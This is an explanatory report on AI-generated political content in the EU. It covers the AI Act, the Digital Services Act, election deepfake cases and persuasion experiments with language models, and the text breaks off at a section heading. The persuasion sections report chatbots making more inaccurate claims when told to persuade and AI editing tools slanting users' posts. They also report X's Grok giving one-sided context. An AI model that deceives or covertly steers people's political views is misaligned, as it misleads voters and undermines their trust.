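# AI-generated political content under EU law: fundamental rights, the rule of law and the AI Act

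## What is AI-generated political content, and which EU laws apply to it?

AI-generated political content is text, images, audio or video that is made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) and concerns candidates, parties, elections or public policy. It includes both a campaign leaflet translated by a language model and a forged recording of a party leader. *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes fake audio clips that circulated shortly before Slovakia's 2023 elections, in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss election fraud and a rise in beer prices.

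No single European Union (EU) law covers all of this. *Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework*, a study by Becker Castellaro, Lleshi and Müller for the election-support organisation International IDEA, concentrates on five regulations. The AI Act (2024) sets rules for AI systems and the models inside them. The Digital Services Act (2022) covers online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (2016), covers the handling of personal data. A 2024 regulation covers political advertising, and the European Media Freedom Act (2024) covers news media. National laws on elections, defamation and crime also apply.

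### Deception, satire and ordinary campaigning

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive others or to gain something, and that is likely to cause public harm. The same content is misinformation when people spread it without that intent. Whoever forged the Slovak clips and released them to fool voters spread disinformation, while a voter who forwarded them believing they were real spread misinformation.

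The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, defines foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) in *The threat landscape* as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and those behind it may be states, other groups or their proxies. The EEAS's *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) keeps the same definition. On this reading, FIMI depends more on conduct than on truth, so a campaign can include a true story pushed by a network of fake accounts but not a lie that one citizen tells on her own initiative. Bentzen cites Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned campaign that impersonated more than 80 organisations in the first three months of 2025, partly by copying logos and manipulating the voices of staff.

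Satire also attributes invented words to politicians, but the satirist expects the audience to notice. Ordinary AI-assisted campaigning involves no deception. For example, a candidate's office may use a chatbot to draft a speech, or an image generator to show what a new tram line would look like. The software can be the same in every case. Content can also move from one category to another after publication, as when someone reposts a sketch from a comedy programme without the programme's name.

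Under Article 3(60) of the AI Act, a deep fake is an image, sound recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI. It must resemble a person, object, place, entity or event that exists, and people could wrongly take it to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, splits this definition into three conditions, all of which must hold: the content closely resembles its subject; the subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed; and the content could mislead a person about its authenticity or truth. Context and the audience's expectations matter for the third condition, so special effects in a feature film will usually not qualify. The definition does not cover text, but the Act has a separate rule for AI-written text on matters of public interest. It also excludes what Bentzen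 calls cheap fakes, which people make with conventional editing tools.

None of these categories settles whether content is illegal. Content is illegal when a particular rule of EU or national law forbids it, such as a national defamation law. "Harmful" describes an effect, and EU law contains no general ban on harmful or untrue political statements. A false claim about a candidate's plans can therefore distort an election and still be lawful, which is why the EEAS can call most foreign manipulation non-illegal. EU legislators have mostly responded to lawful but harmful content by imposing duties of transparency and care. In its account of the Digital Services Act, *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift of attention from illegal content towards the effects that platforms' design, recommendations and moderation have on people's rights. Transparency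 does not make content lawful, because a video may carry every notice that the AI Act requires and still break another rule.

### From the model to the audience

EU law divides responsibility for a piece of content among the people and companies that handle it on its way to the voter. The process usually starts with a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. Large language models are the best-known kind. The AI Act places extra duties on the makers of the most advanced models because of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities.

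An AI system, such as a chatbot or a video generator, combines a model with the interface and other software that the public needs to use it. The provider is the person or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this definition to both free and paid products, and to companies outside the EU that offer their systems on the EU market. A company that retrains someone else's generator and releases it under its own brand becomes the provider of a new system. Providers of systems that generate content must mark the output with a machine-readable signal, such as metadata or a watermark, so that software can detect its origin.

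A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal non-professional activity. In certain cases, deployers must add a label, meaning a notice that people can see or hear. "Authority" means responsibility for deciding to use the system and how to use it, and does not require technical control. If newspaper editors write with AI on their employer's instructions, the deployer is the newspaper, not the editors. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer either. An organisation can be both a provider and a deployer, for example when it builds a video generator and then makes deep fakes with it.

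A platform that only carries other people's content is neither the provider nor the deployer of the AI that made it. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but platforms' legal duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act. That Act places the heaviest duties on very large platforms, which are online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, which under this Act are risks to elections, public debate, rights or other public interests that arise from the design or use of the service. The term has a different meaning in the AI Act. When a very large platform builds a chatbot into its service, both Acts apply.

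Voters, at the end of the chain, mainly have rights rather than duties. The GDPR protects the personal data that campaigns use to select their audiences, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to the authority that supervises AI products.

| Stage | Who carries the main duties | Main EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Maker of the general-purpose model | AI Act |
| AI system | Provider | AI Act |
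| Use and publication | Deployer; advertiser; news publisher | AI Act; political advertising regulation; Media Freedom Act; GDPR |
| Platform | Platform operator, with extra duties for very large platforms | Digital Services Act; political advertising regulation |
| Audience | Anyone who uses voters' personal data | GDPR; political advertising regulation |

### Which texts bind, and who interprets them

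The Treaties between the member states stand at the top of EU law. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists democracy, the rule of law and human rights among the Union's founding values. As Becker Castellaro and colleagues explain, Article 6(1) gives the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) the same legal value as the Treaties. The Charter binds EU bodies, and it binds member states when they apply EU law. A law that limits a Charter right must be proportionate, meaning that it must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for that aim, and do no more harm than its benefits justify.

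Regulations rank below the Treaties and the Charter and must comply with them. The Commission proposes a regulation, and the European Parliament adopts it jointly with the Council, which consists of national ministers. The regulation then applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 16 June, is one step in adopting a regulation that amends the AI Act. The Commission based its proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for its internal market. This choice is typical because the EU has only limited power over elections and regulates political content largely through laws on products and services.

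The Commission issues guidelines to explain how it interprets a regulation. They do not bind courts or companies, but in practice companies can learn from them what supervisors are likely to expect. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved the text of the guidelines on marking and labelling thirteen days before those duties began. It postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, and the guidelines were to apply only from adoption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, offers the text in 23 languages and refers to it as adopted.

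The AI Office, part of the European Commission, encourages and supports the drafting of voluntary codes of practice. A Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content appeared on 10 June 2026, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged it adequate. Signatories can point to the code to show that they meet their duties, whereas other companies must show this in some other way and can expect more questions from the authorities. The Commission overstates the benefit when it recommends signing as a "legally certain" way of demonstrating compliance. According to the preamble to the 2026 amending regulation, such codes have only "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so a signatory could follow the code and still lose in court.

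Only the Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, can give a binding interpretation of the Treaties, the Charter or a regulation for the whole Union. National courts apply EU law and refer unclear points to the Court of Justice. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, is a separate institution that interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, although the Court of Justice takes its judgments into account.

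### When the AI Act's rules begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed several of the start dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Labelling by deployers; marking by providers of new systems |
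| 2 December 2026 | Marking by providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI systems in the uses that the Act lists |

The date for model makers comes from the original Article 113, reproduced on the website *EU AI Act*, and the amendment did not change it. The entry for 2 December 2026 marks the end of a four-month grace period, which legislators granted so that providers of existing generators could adapt without disrupting the market. The grace period does not cover the labels deployers must add. Deployers do not have to retroactively label deep fakes generated before 2 August 2026. For text, whether the new rule applies depends on the publication date, so it covers an article AI-generated in July and published in September.

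High-risk AI systems are those intended for purposes that the Act lists as needing strict checks before and during use. The rules for these systems were also due to apply in August 2026. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, they were delayed because technical standards and guidance were late and member states were late in setting up their supervisory authorities. The postponement has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 is generally exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

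### The example: a candidate withdraws

In October 2025, during Ireland's presidential election, a fake RTÉ news bulletin appeared on Facebook. In it, an AI version of a well-known newsreader announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly was leaving the race. A news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights*, dates the post to the Tuesday before the Friday vote. According to the Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), the video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views. Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the account behind it after a newspaper contacted the company. RTÉ, the broadcaster, reported that Meta acted under its own standards on impersonation. X left copies online with the notice "manipulated media".

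Now suppose a similar case under the rules of today. Three days before a national vote, a realistic AI-made video on a very large platform shows a candidate announcing her withdrawal. She is a real person, she is still standing, and she never spoke the words. The video has no label. Any of four senders might have made and posted it:

- A rival party's campaign team, whose paid staff use a commercial video generator and post from the party's account.
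- An unpaid private supporter of the rival, who makes the video at home and posts it on a personal account.
- A news site run on AI text. Its software picks up a false rumour, writes an article that reports the withdrawal as fact and generates the video to illustrate it, and nobody checks either before publication.
- A contractor for a foreign state, working for pay from outside the EU through accounts that pose as local voters.

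Voters see and hear the same content in every case. The campaign team and the contractor intend to deceive, so both spread disinformation, and the contractor's work is also foreign information manipulation. The news site's operator may believe the story, which would make it misinformation. The supporter is harder to classify, because the video may have been meant to mislead strangers or may have started as a joke among friends.

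## How common is AI-generated political content in Europe, and does it change votes?

In the European campaigns where researchers have measured it, AI-generated content made up a small share of political posts, but a few accounts reached very large audiences with it. Experiments show that AI can change people's political opinions, at least for a while. No one knows whether it has changed the result of a European election. Both how common this content is and how it affects voters matter when judging whether limits on political speech are proportionate.

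### How much AI content do campaigns contain?

The Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025 produced one of the most detailed counts of AI-generated political content. The HEIO Consortium's *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2026) describes how five monitoring organisations followed 3,448 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X for the last six weeks of the campaign. The accounts belonged to parties, candidates, commentators, meme pages and influencers. Detection software scored every image and video still, and research assistants checked by hand whatever the software rated as more than 10 per cent likely to be AI-made. They confirmed AI visuals in 845 of more than 65,000 posts, or 1.3 per cent. The true share of AI content was probably higher, since the count leaves out AI-written text and any images the software missed.

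About half of these images were decorative, such as landscapes or invented volunteers. The rest were meant to persuade, and far-right accounts often used racist imagery to do so. On Facebook, the median post with AI visuals drew about 23 times as much engagement as the median post without them. On TikTok, posts without AI visuals drew more engagement, and on Instagram and X there was no significant difference.

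Two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right party, the PVV, created and shared AI images on a Facebook page whose name translates as "We will not press charges against Geert Wilders". The page became the most popular political page in the Netherlands, with 74 million views between June and October. That total can count the same person many times, and the country has about 18 million people. The HEIO Consortium could not establish whether such posts did well because audiences liked them or because Facebook's recommendation system favoured provocative images, so the figure of 23 does not show that using AI makes a post more popular.

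Counts also depend on what researchers look for. The consortium cites a tally by the magazine Wired of only 78 confirmed deepfakes in elections worldwide in 2024. Its own figure for one country is ten times higher because it includes every synthetic image, even obvious cartoons. A follow-up project covered 30 Dutch municipalities before the local elections of March 2026. The University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) reports that researchers found 192 posts with AI visuals in the project's first ten days, and that the PVV was again the largest producer. In Lelystad, its candidates posted 37 of the 46 AI items.

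Studies of other countries also find heavy use on the right. About 7 per cent of posts from the main accounts of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a German far-right party, contained synthetic media during the 2025 federal election, according to research cited in Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025). In Poland's presidential election that year, several of the 13 candidates used AI, and supporters of the eventual winner, Karol Nawrocki, shared pictures of smiling, AI-generated citizens holding signs with his name.

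In *Artificial Elections*, the research group AI Forensics reported finding 51 AI-generated images in French party posts around the European and legislative elections of 2024. *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) examined official party accounts on five platforms between 14 January and 14 March for the 2026 municipal elections. It describes AI images as increasingly replacing campaign material made by people. Renaissance, the party of President Macron, and the far-right Reconquête stood out for their use of AI images, while the Communist Party had only one example. The second study covered only parties competing in the municipal elections, so the two studies cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

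Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, which the governing party, Fidesz, lost, may be the most intensive case so far. Krekó, Demény and colleagues argue in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that Fidesz used AI-driven disinformation to a degree no other EU country had experienced. AI videos showed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine's president. Pro-government media circulated an AI-written "programme" of his party, Tisza, that included a tax on pets. In a telephone survey of 1,000 adults in late March, 73 per cent said they had seen AI-generated content on social media, and 37 per cent said manipulated content had fooled them at some point. These answers are a rough guide, because people cannot report deception they did not notice.

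### Who makes it?

Most of the content described above came from parties, politicians and their supporters, partly because researchers who start from a list of party accounts will mostly find material made by parties. Evidence about foreign actors comes from investigations of particular networks, which show that the activity exists but not how common it is.

The OECD's database of AI incidents includes two French cases. *AI-Generated Disinformation Targets Paris Municipal Election Candidates* (2026) describes fake news sites run from South Asia that published sensational AI-generated stories about candidates for mayor of Paris. The operators mainly wanted money, and the stories drew limited engagement. *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026) attributes deepfakes of Raphaël Glucksmann, a likely contender in France's 2027 presidential election,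 to the Russian-linked group Storm-1516. The database's summaries are AI-generated and do not represent the OECD's official views.

Foreign interference often does not require synthetic content. In the Netherlands, the HEIO Consortium traced about 23,000 accounts from Vietnam that mass-liked the Facebook page of the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans, and 550 accounts in West Africa that reposted Dutch political content on X. The consortium could not link the West African accounts to a state. Euronews (2026) reported a complaint about fake websites and accounts in a suspected foreign smear campaign against candidates of the French party France Unbowed.

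In Ireland, Facebook users shared the fake bulletin claiming that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn nearly 200 times, The Irish Times reported, and The Irish Post reported that the account's fake videos had nearly 200,000 views. Connolly called the bulletin a "disgraceful attempt to mislead voters" (Osborne, *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says*). She won the election, but the video may still have lost her votes.

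### Can AI change political opinions?

The largest experiments have tested chatbots that argue with people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science, studied 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. After conversations averaging nine minutes, participants were about 9 points closer to that position than a control group. The researchers estimated a shift of almost 16 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

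A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift produced by OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, whichever method the researchers tried, which weakens the common fear that AI will persuade mainly through personal data. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear gain from tailored messages, but unlike Hackenburg's team, they found no clear gain from interaction either. Hackenburg's team used a much larger sample than earlier studies and could detect smaller differences, so their result on conversation deserves more weight.

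The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation, and more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, fact-checking software rated 62 per cent of its claims as accurate, against 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. However, the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think the errors are probably a by-product of producing so many claims.

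*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second series of experiments, which compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

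The same team contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. A single conversation with AI therefore has only a small effect after many months, but the effect on election day is far larger if the conversation takes place in the last week of a campaign.

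*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to a model changes people's support for candidates, rather than their opinions about policy. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 people in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Lin's team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to a summary of Lin's paper, the shifts in candidate preference were larger than those usually found for political advertising, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), add that a model can spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides even when instructed to be truthful.

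*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI also had sizeable effects on behaviour such as donating money. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that people who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave a children's charity about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect the effect. They also note earlier evidence that a change in attitude may not predict a change in behaviour.

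### When AI edits what people write

AI tools that polish users' posts may change political debate without anyone intending it, and their influence may be harder to notice than that of a chatbot arguing for a candidate. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the author's meaning. The resulting posts leaned in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

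The researchers then built a mathematical model of how such slants travel through a social network. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step t, person i forms a new opinion x as follows:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

Here λᵢ is the weight that the person gives to her original opinion, Wᵢⱼ is the influence that person j has on her, and f is the change that AI makes to an opinion before others see it. In the simplest version, f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν, so every edit pulls an opinion slightly towards a fixed point ν. Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.9. One edit then moves a post by only 0.03. But if people give their original opinion a weight of 0.2, the group eventually settles at about 0.59, almost three times as far from its starting point. The shift grows because people react to edited posts and then write new ones, which AI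 edits again.

Real users differ from one another, and many never use such tools. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on data from real social networks, but did not measure whether any voter's opinion changed. However, their audit of a feature on X shows that the slant can come from a platform's own choices. When X's chatbot Grok explained posts about abortion, it supplied supporting context more often for anti-abortion posts than for posts on the other side, and the researchers traced this to one instruction from X. This kind of slant can occur without false statements or fake people, so rules against deep fakes would not cover it.

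### Why an experimental effect is not an election result

Everyone in an experiment's treatment group sees the message, whereas most people never see a given message in a campaign. If 2 per cent of voters had a conversation that moved each of them by 10 points, average opinion in the electorate would move by only 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that, in mass persuasion in general, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness.

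The typical conversation in their 2026 study lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid to take the survey. Few people choose to spend that long discussing housing policy with a stranger's chatbot. Nature Asia adds that the participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real political settings. It is unclear whether the experiments understate or overstate the effect, because a warning might put people on guard, but people who sign up for a study may also listen more patiently than other voters.

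The experiments usually measured one persuader without an opponent, but in a campaign voters also hear rivals respond, journalists check claims and friends disagree. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot becomes less persuasive when people see it as politically biased, so opponents could weaken its influence by accusing it of bias. Krekó and colleagues attribute the limited success of Fidesz's AI campaign in Hungary partly to a challenger who contested its claims directly and whom voters trusted more than the prime minister. They think early warnings about manipulation also helped. Of those surveyed, 90 per cent called the use of AI-generated or manipulated content in politics entirely unacceptable.

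Prior loyalty matters most when people vote. Someone whose support for a tax rises from 20 to 30 points out of 100 still opposes it, and even someone who changes sides on one issue may vote the same way because of party, family or the state of the economy. Experiments can therefore greatly shift people's views on policy statements without changing most of their votes.

These reasons apply less well to the fake withdrawal video. It makes a factual claim that could lead a supporter to stay at home or vote for someone else without changing her opinion of the candidate. Her loyalty would do little to prevent this, and the effect would not have months to fade. However, the candidate can disprove the claim by appearing in public. None of the persuasion experiments tested this kind of lie, so their figures don't measure how many votes it would change.

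### Doubt about genuine recordings

AI may do harm even when nobody believes a particular fake. If voters know that recordings can be synthetic, a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake. Democracy Reporting International lists this advantage, known as the "liar's dividend", among the dangers it foresaw before generative AI became widely available. The election counts do not show how often this happens, because researchers looked for synthetic posts and not for genuine recordings that politicians disowned.

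There is better evidence that people are unsure what is authentic. In the Hungarian survey, 52 per cent of those who had encountered deepfake videos said they had been unsure whether a video was authentic. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and media than to change any one candidate's popularity. If so, the loss of trust would be a more important harm than any direct effect on a candidate's support.

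But voters can be unsure about a video without rejecting true ones. Some doubt is sensible when fakes are common, and a voter who waits for a second source is better protected than one who believes everything. There is also evidence from Hungary against a general collapse of trust. Krekó and colleagues report that independent online media built a substantial audience there and that their investigations weakened official narratives. Distrust also has older causes, and politicians can fuel it without AI. From election day onwards, the HEIO Consortium counted more than 2,000 messages on X alleging fraud in the Dutch election, and Wilders himself amplified baseless claims.

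### Is the alarm exaggerated?

Sceptics can point out that many observers expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections, yet few deepfakes came to light. In November 2025 Democracy Reporting International, which had warned about the technology for years, wrote that deepfake disinformation had not yet "materialised systematically". Most AI images in campaigns are decoration or open propaganda, and someone who shares a crude AI cartoon about migrants could have shared a crude drawing before. Campaigns rarely struggled to produce content. They compete for attention, and AI does not create more of it. Jungherr and other scholars, whom Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, argue that reporting concentrates on deepfakes and extreme cases and neglects routine uses, some of which are helpful. *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study for the Council of Europe by Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026), mentions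 translation, accessibility for people with disabilities and cheaper outreach for organisations with little money. A broad restriction would burden these uses to prevent an electoral effect that nobody has demonstrated.

Those who take the threat more seriously reply that averages are the wrong measure. An election can turn on a few thousand votes, and a false video in the last days may matter even if 99 per cent of posts are harmless. The technology has also improved since the reassuring counts of 2024. The HEIO Consortium found videos made within minutes that would have needed a large production budget two years earlier. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the long conversations that persuaded people in experiments may become more common. Some harm also occurs without persuasion. Journalists found dozens of death threats against Timmermans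 under the AI images on the PVV members' Facebook page. The page disappeared after his party filed a criminal complaint. Observers from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, recorded concern that AI content made it harder for Dutch voters to reach informed decisions, although the HEIO Consortium judged the election free and fair.

The sceptics are right about the present scale of deepfakes in Europe, and the evidence gives little support to restricting AI in campaigns in general. The case for restrictions is stronger for a deceptive video close to polling day, a threat against a candidate, or a chatbot with a hidden slant that reaches millions of people. Krekó and colleagues, who documented the heaviest use of AI in any of these campaigns, take a similar view. They would reserve the strictest scrutiny for content meant to deceive,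 such as a deepfake that misleads voters about what an opponent has said, and accept most everyday use of AI as a normal part of politics.

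## When is AI-generated political content ethically wrong, and when is restricting it wrong?

Political content made with AI can be ethically wrong even if it changes no votes. Critics object mainly that it may deceive voters, manipulate them, use someone's face or voice without consent, or damage the shared information that people need to govern themselves. One video can do all four, but each wrong can also occur alone, so a rule against one may not prevent the others. Restricting political content can also be wrong, mostly for reasons that long predate AI.

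### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion can mean any attempt to change someone's mind. This section uses the narrower sense from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is offering reasons that a person can consciously evaluate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that a rational persuader is open about the goal and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the other person examines it.

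*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. On a broader definition, it is enough that the deceiver does not believe the claim. Under the broader definition, the operator of the AI news site would be a deceiver if he read the withdrawal story, had no idea whether it was true and published it anyway.

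People can deceive others without saying anything false. Philosophers call a true statement a palter when it is meant to suggest something false. Suppose a candidate loses her voice, and a rival posts that she has "cancelled every event this week", hoping readers will conclude she has withdrawn from the race. The post is accurate, but it deceives anyone who draws that conclusion.

Manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three groups, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with some cases. Requiring manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, which their targets usually notice, while counting every appeal to emotion includes graphic warnings about smoking. A workable definition, close to one by the philosopher Robert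 Noggle, is influence that works by leading someone into a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, a fear out of proportion to the danger, or a choice made under pressure against the person's better judgement. Under this definition, deception is one kind of manipulation.

A true message can also manipulate. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the "Willie Horton" advertisement from the 1988 US presidential election. It concerned a Black man convicted of murder who committed further violent crimes while on temporary release from prison in Massachusetts, where the Democratic candidate, Michael Dukakis, was governor. The crimes were real, but critics say the advertisement worked by stirring up racial fear. Its defenders can answer that the release programme was a fair issue. A fact-checker could not settle this dispute, because it is about how much weight one terrible case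 deserved.

Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to direct her own life. Noggle adds that it threatens the consent that democratic government depends on. Sarah Buss objects that people who have been manipulated still make their own choices. A supporter who stays at home because of the withdrawal video does make her own choice, but it defeats the aim she was trying to serve.

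### Is an accurate chatbot persuading or manipulating?

Suppose a party runs a chatbot that writes fluently, adapts its arguments to each voter and never says anything false. It persuades voters rather than manipulating them if they know whom it works for and would still find its arguments good after learning what it left out. Adapting an argument is not wrong in itself, since a good canvasser also talks about bus fares to people who take the bus. It becomes manipulation when the chatbot uses information about a voter to find a weakness, such as loneliness or panic about money, instead of a relevant reason. Accuracy is only a partial defence, because a selection of true facts can leave a false impression.

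AI persuasion is harder to judge ethically when it depends on speed. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its advantage over expert human persuaders when it had to write at human speed and length. A faster chatbot may persuade voters by giving them more reasons to weigh, or it may impress them with the number of claims, largely regardless of their merits. A shift in opinion does not by itself show which happened.

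Many definitions of manipulation also require intent, which a chatbot may not have. The philosopher Michael Klenk instead treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone tries to influence people without caring whether the method gives them reasons. CETEP's policy brief *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026) argues that the AI Act's definition of manipulation is too narrow, and therefore recommends that EU law cover such "careless influence". Under this approach, a company is responsible if it trains a chatbot to win votes and never checks how the chatbot does so. However, a campaign jingle is also careless influence in this sense, so a legal rule would need a further condition, such as serious harm.

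### Using a candidate's face and voice

In November 2025, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican running for the US Senate in Georgia, released a video in which his Democratic opponent, Jon Ossoff, appeared to mock farmers by saying, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Hurt and Skeet (2025) report in *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* that Ossoff never said this and that the campaign stood by the video.

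According to Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, a prominent label would not have made the video acceptable. He compares a deep fake to a forged cheque. If someone owes you £50 and you forge her signature to collect exactly that sum, you have still wronged her, because only she had the authority to sign. In the same way, each person has an interest in being the only one who decides what is said and done under their face and voice. If the video is labelled, the audience knows it is forged, but the person shown has still not given permission. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), the philosophers Rini and Cohen use the term "illocutionary wronging" for a related injury, in which a deep fake makes someone appear to perform speech acts that she did not choose.

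The clearest political case is a sexual deep fake of a candidate with "made with AI" written across it, which degrades her even though it deceives nobody. *Deepfakes and Democracy* points out that viewers can associate a person with an act they know never happened. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) provides some experimental support for this. Participants watched fake confessions to crimes or moral failings, and the videos influenced even those who had been warned. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes similar damage to politicians in two countries.

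Kirkpatrick allows caricatures and paintings, because artists interpret their subject through their own skill, but not simulations generated from a person's biometric data. This has an awkward consequence for satire, since a comedian could impersonate a prime minister but an AI version of the same sketch would wrong her, even if the audience got the same joke. He also admits that some readers will not share his starting intuition that a deep fake can wrong its subject even if nobody else ever sees it. His argument is more convincing if lack of consent is a serious but not decisive reason against a deep fake. That reason weighs heavily against sexual images and invented confessions, and much less against an obvious joke about a minister's public conduct. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* likewise treats consent as a key safeguard that can sometimes be waived.

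AI-generated content can deceive voters even when the person it depicts has consented. For example, a candidate might publish an AI video of herself carrying sandbags through a flooded town that she never visited.

### Damage to shared information

Some harm comes from the accumulation of AI-generated content rather than from any single item. CETEP describes a Google Images search for "baby peacock" that returned AI-generated pictures next to photographs. Perhaps nobody meant to mislead, but a person who has never seen a young peacock can no longer rely on the results. In politics, hundreds of AI-written news pages could make it hard to find the one local paper that still sends a reporter to council meetings. CETEP argues that such changes weaken "cognitive agency", people's ability to assess and revise their beliefs independently. Rini adds that recordings discourage public figures from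 lying about what they said, but convincing fakes weaken that check.

Deep fakes have clearly harmed many individuals, mainly women, but not elections. *Deepfakes and Democracy* argues that this is because political debate already contains so much spin and lying that one more source of falsehood makes little difference. If that is right, fakes would do more damage in a more truthful politics, because voters would trust what they saw. That is a reason to guard against fakes, not to leave politics unreformed. Forged banknotes also do more harm where people trust money, but we protect the banknotes rather than put up with a currency that nobody trusts.

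It is hard to blame any one speaker for damage that builds up in this way. Such damage therefore gives little reason to punish individuals, and a better reason to place duties on companies that produce or distribute content on a huge scale.

### The case against restriction

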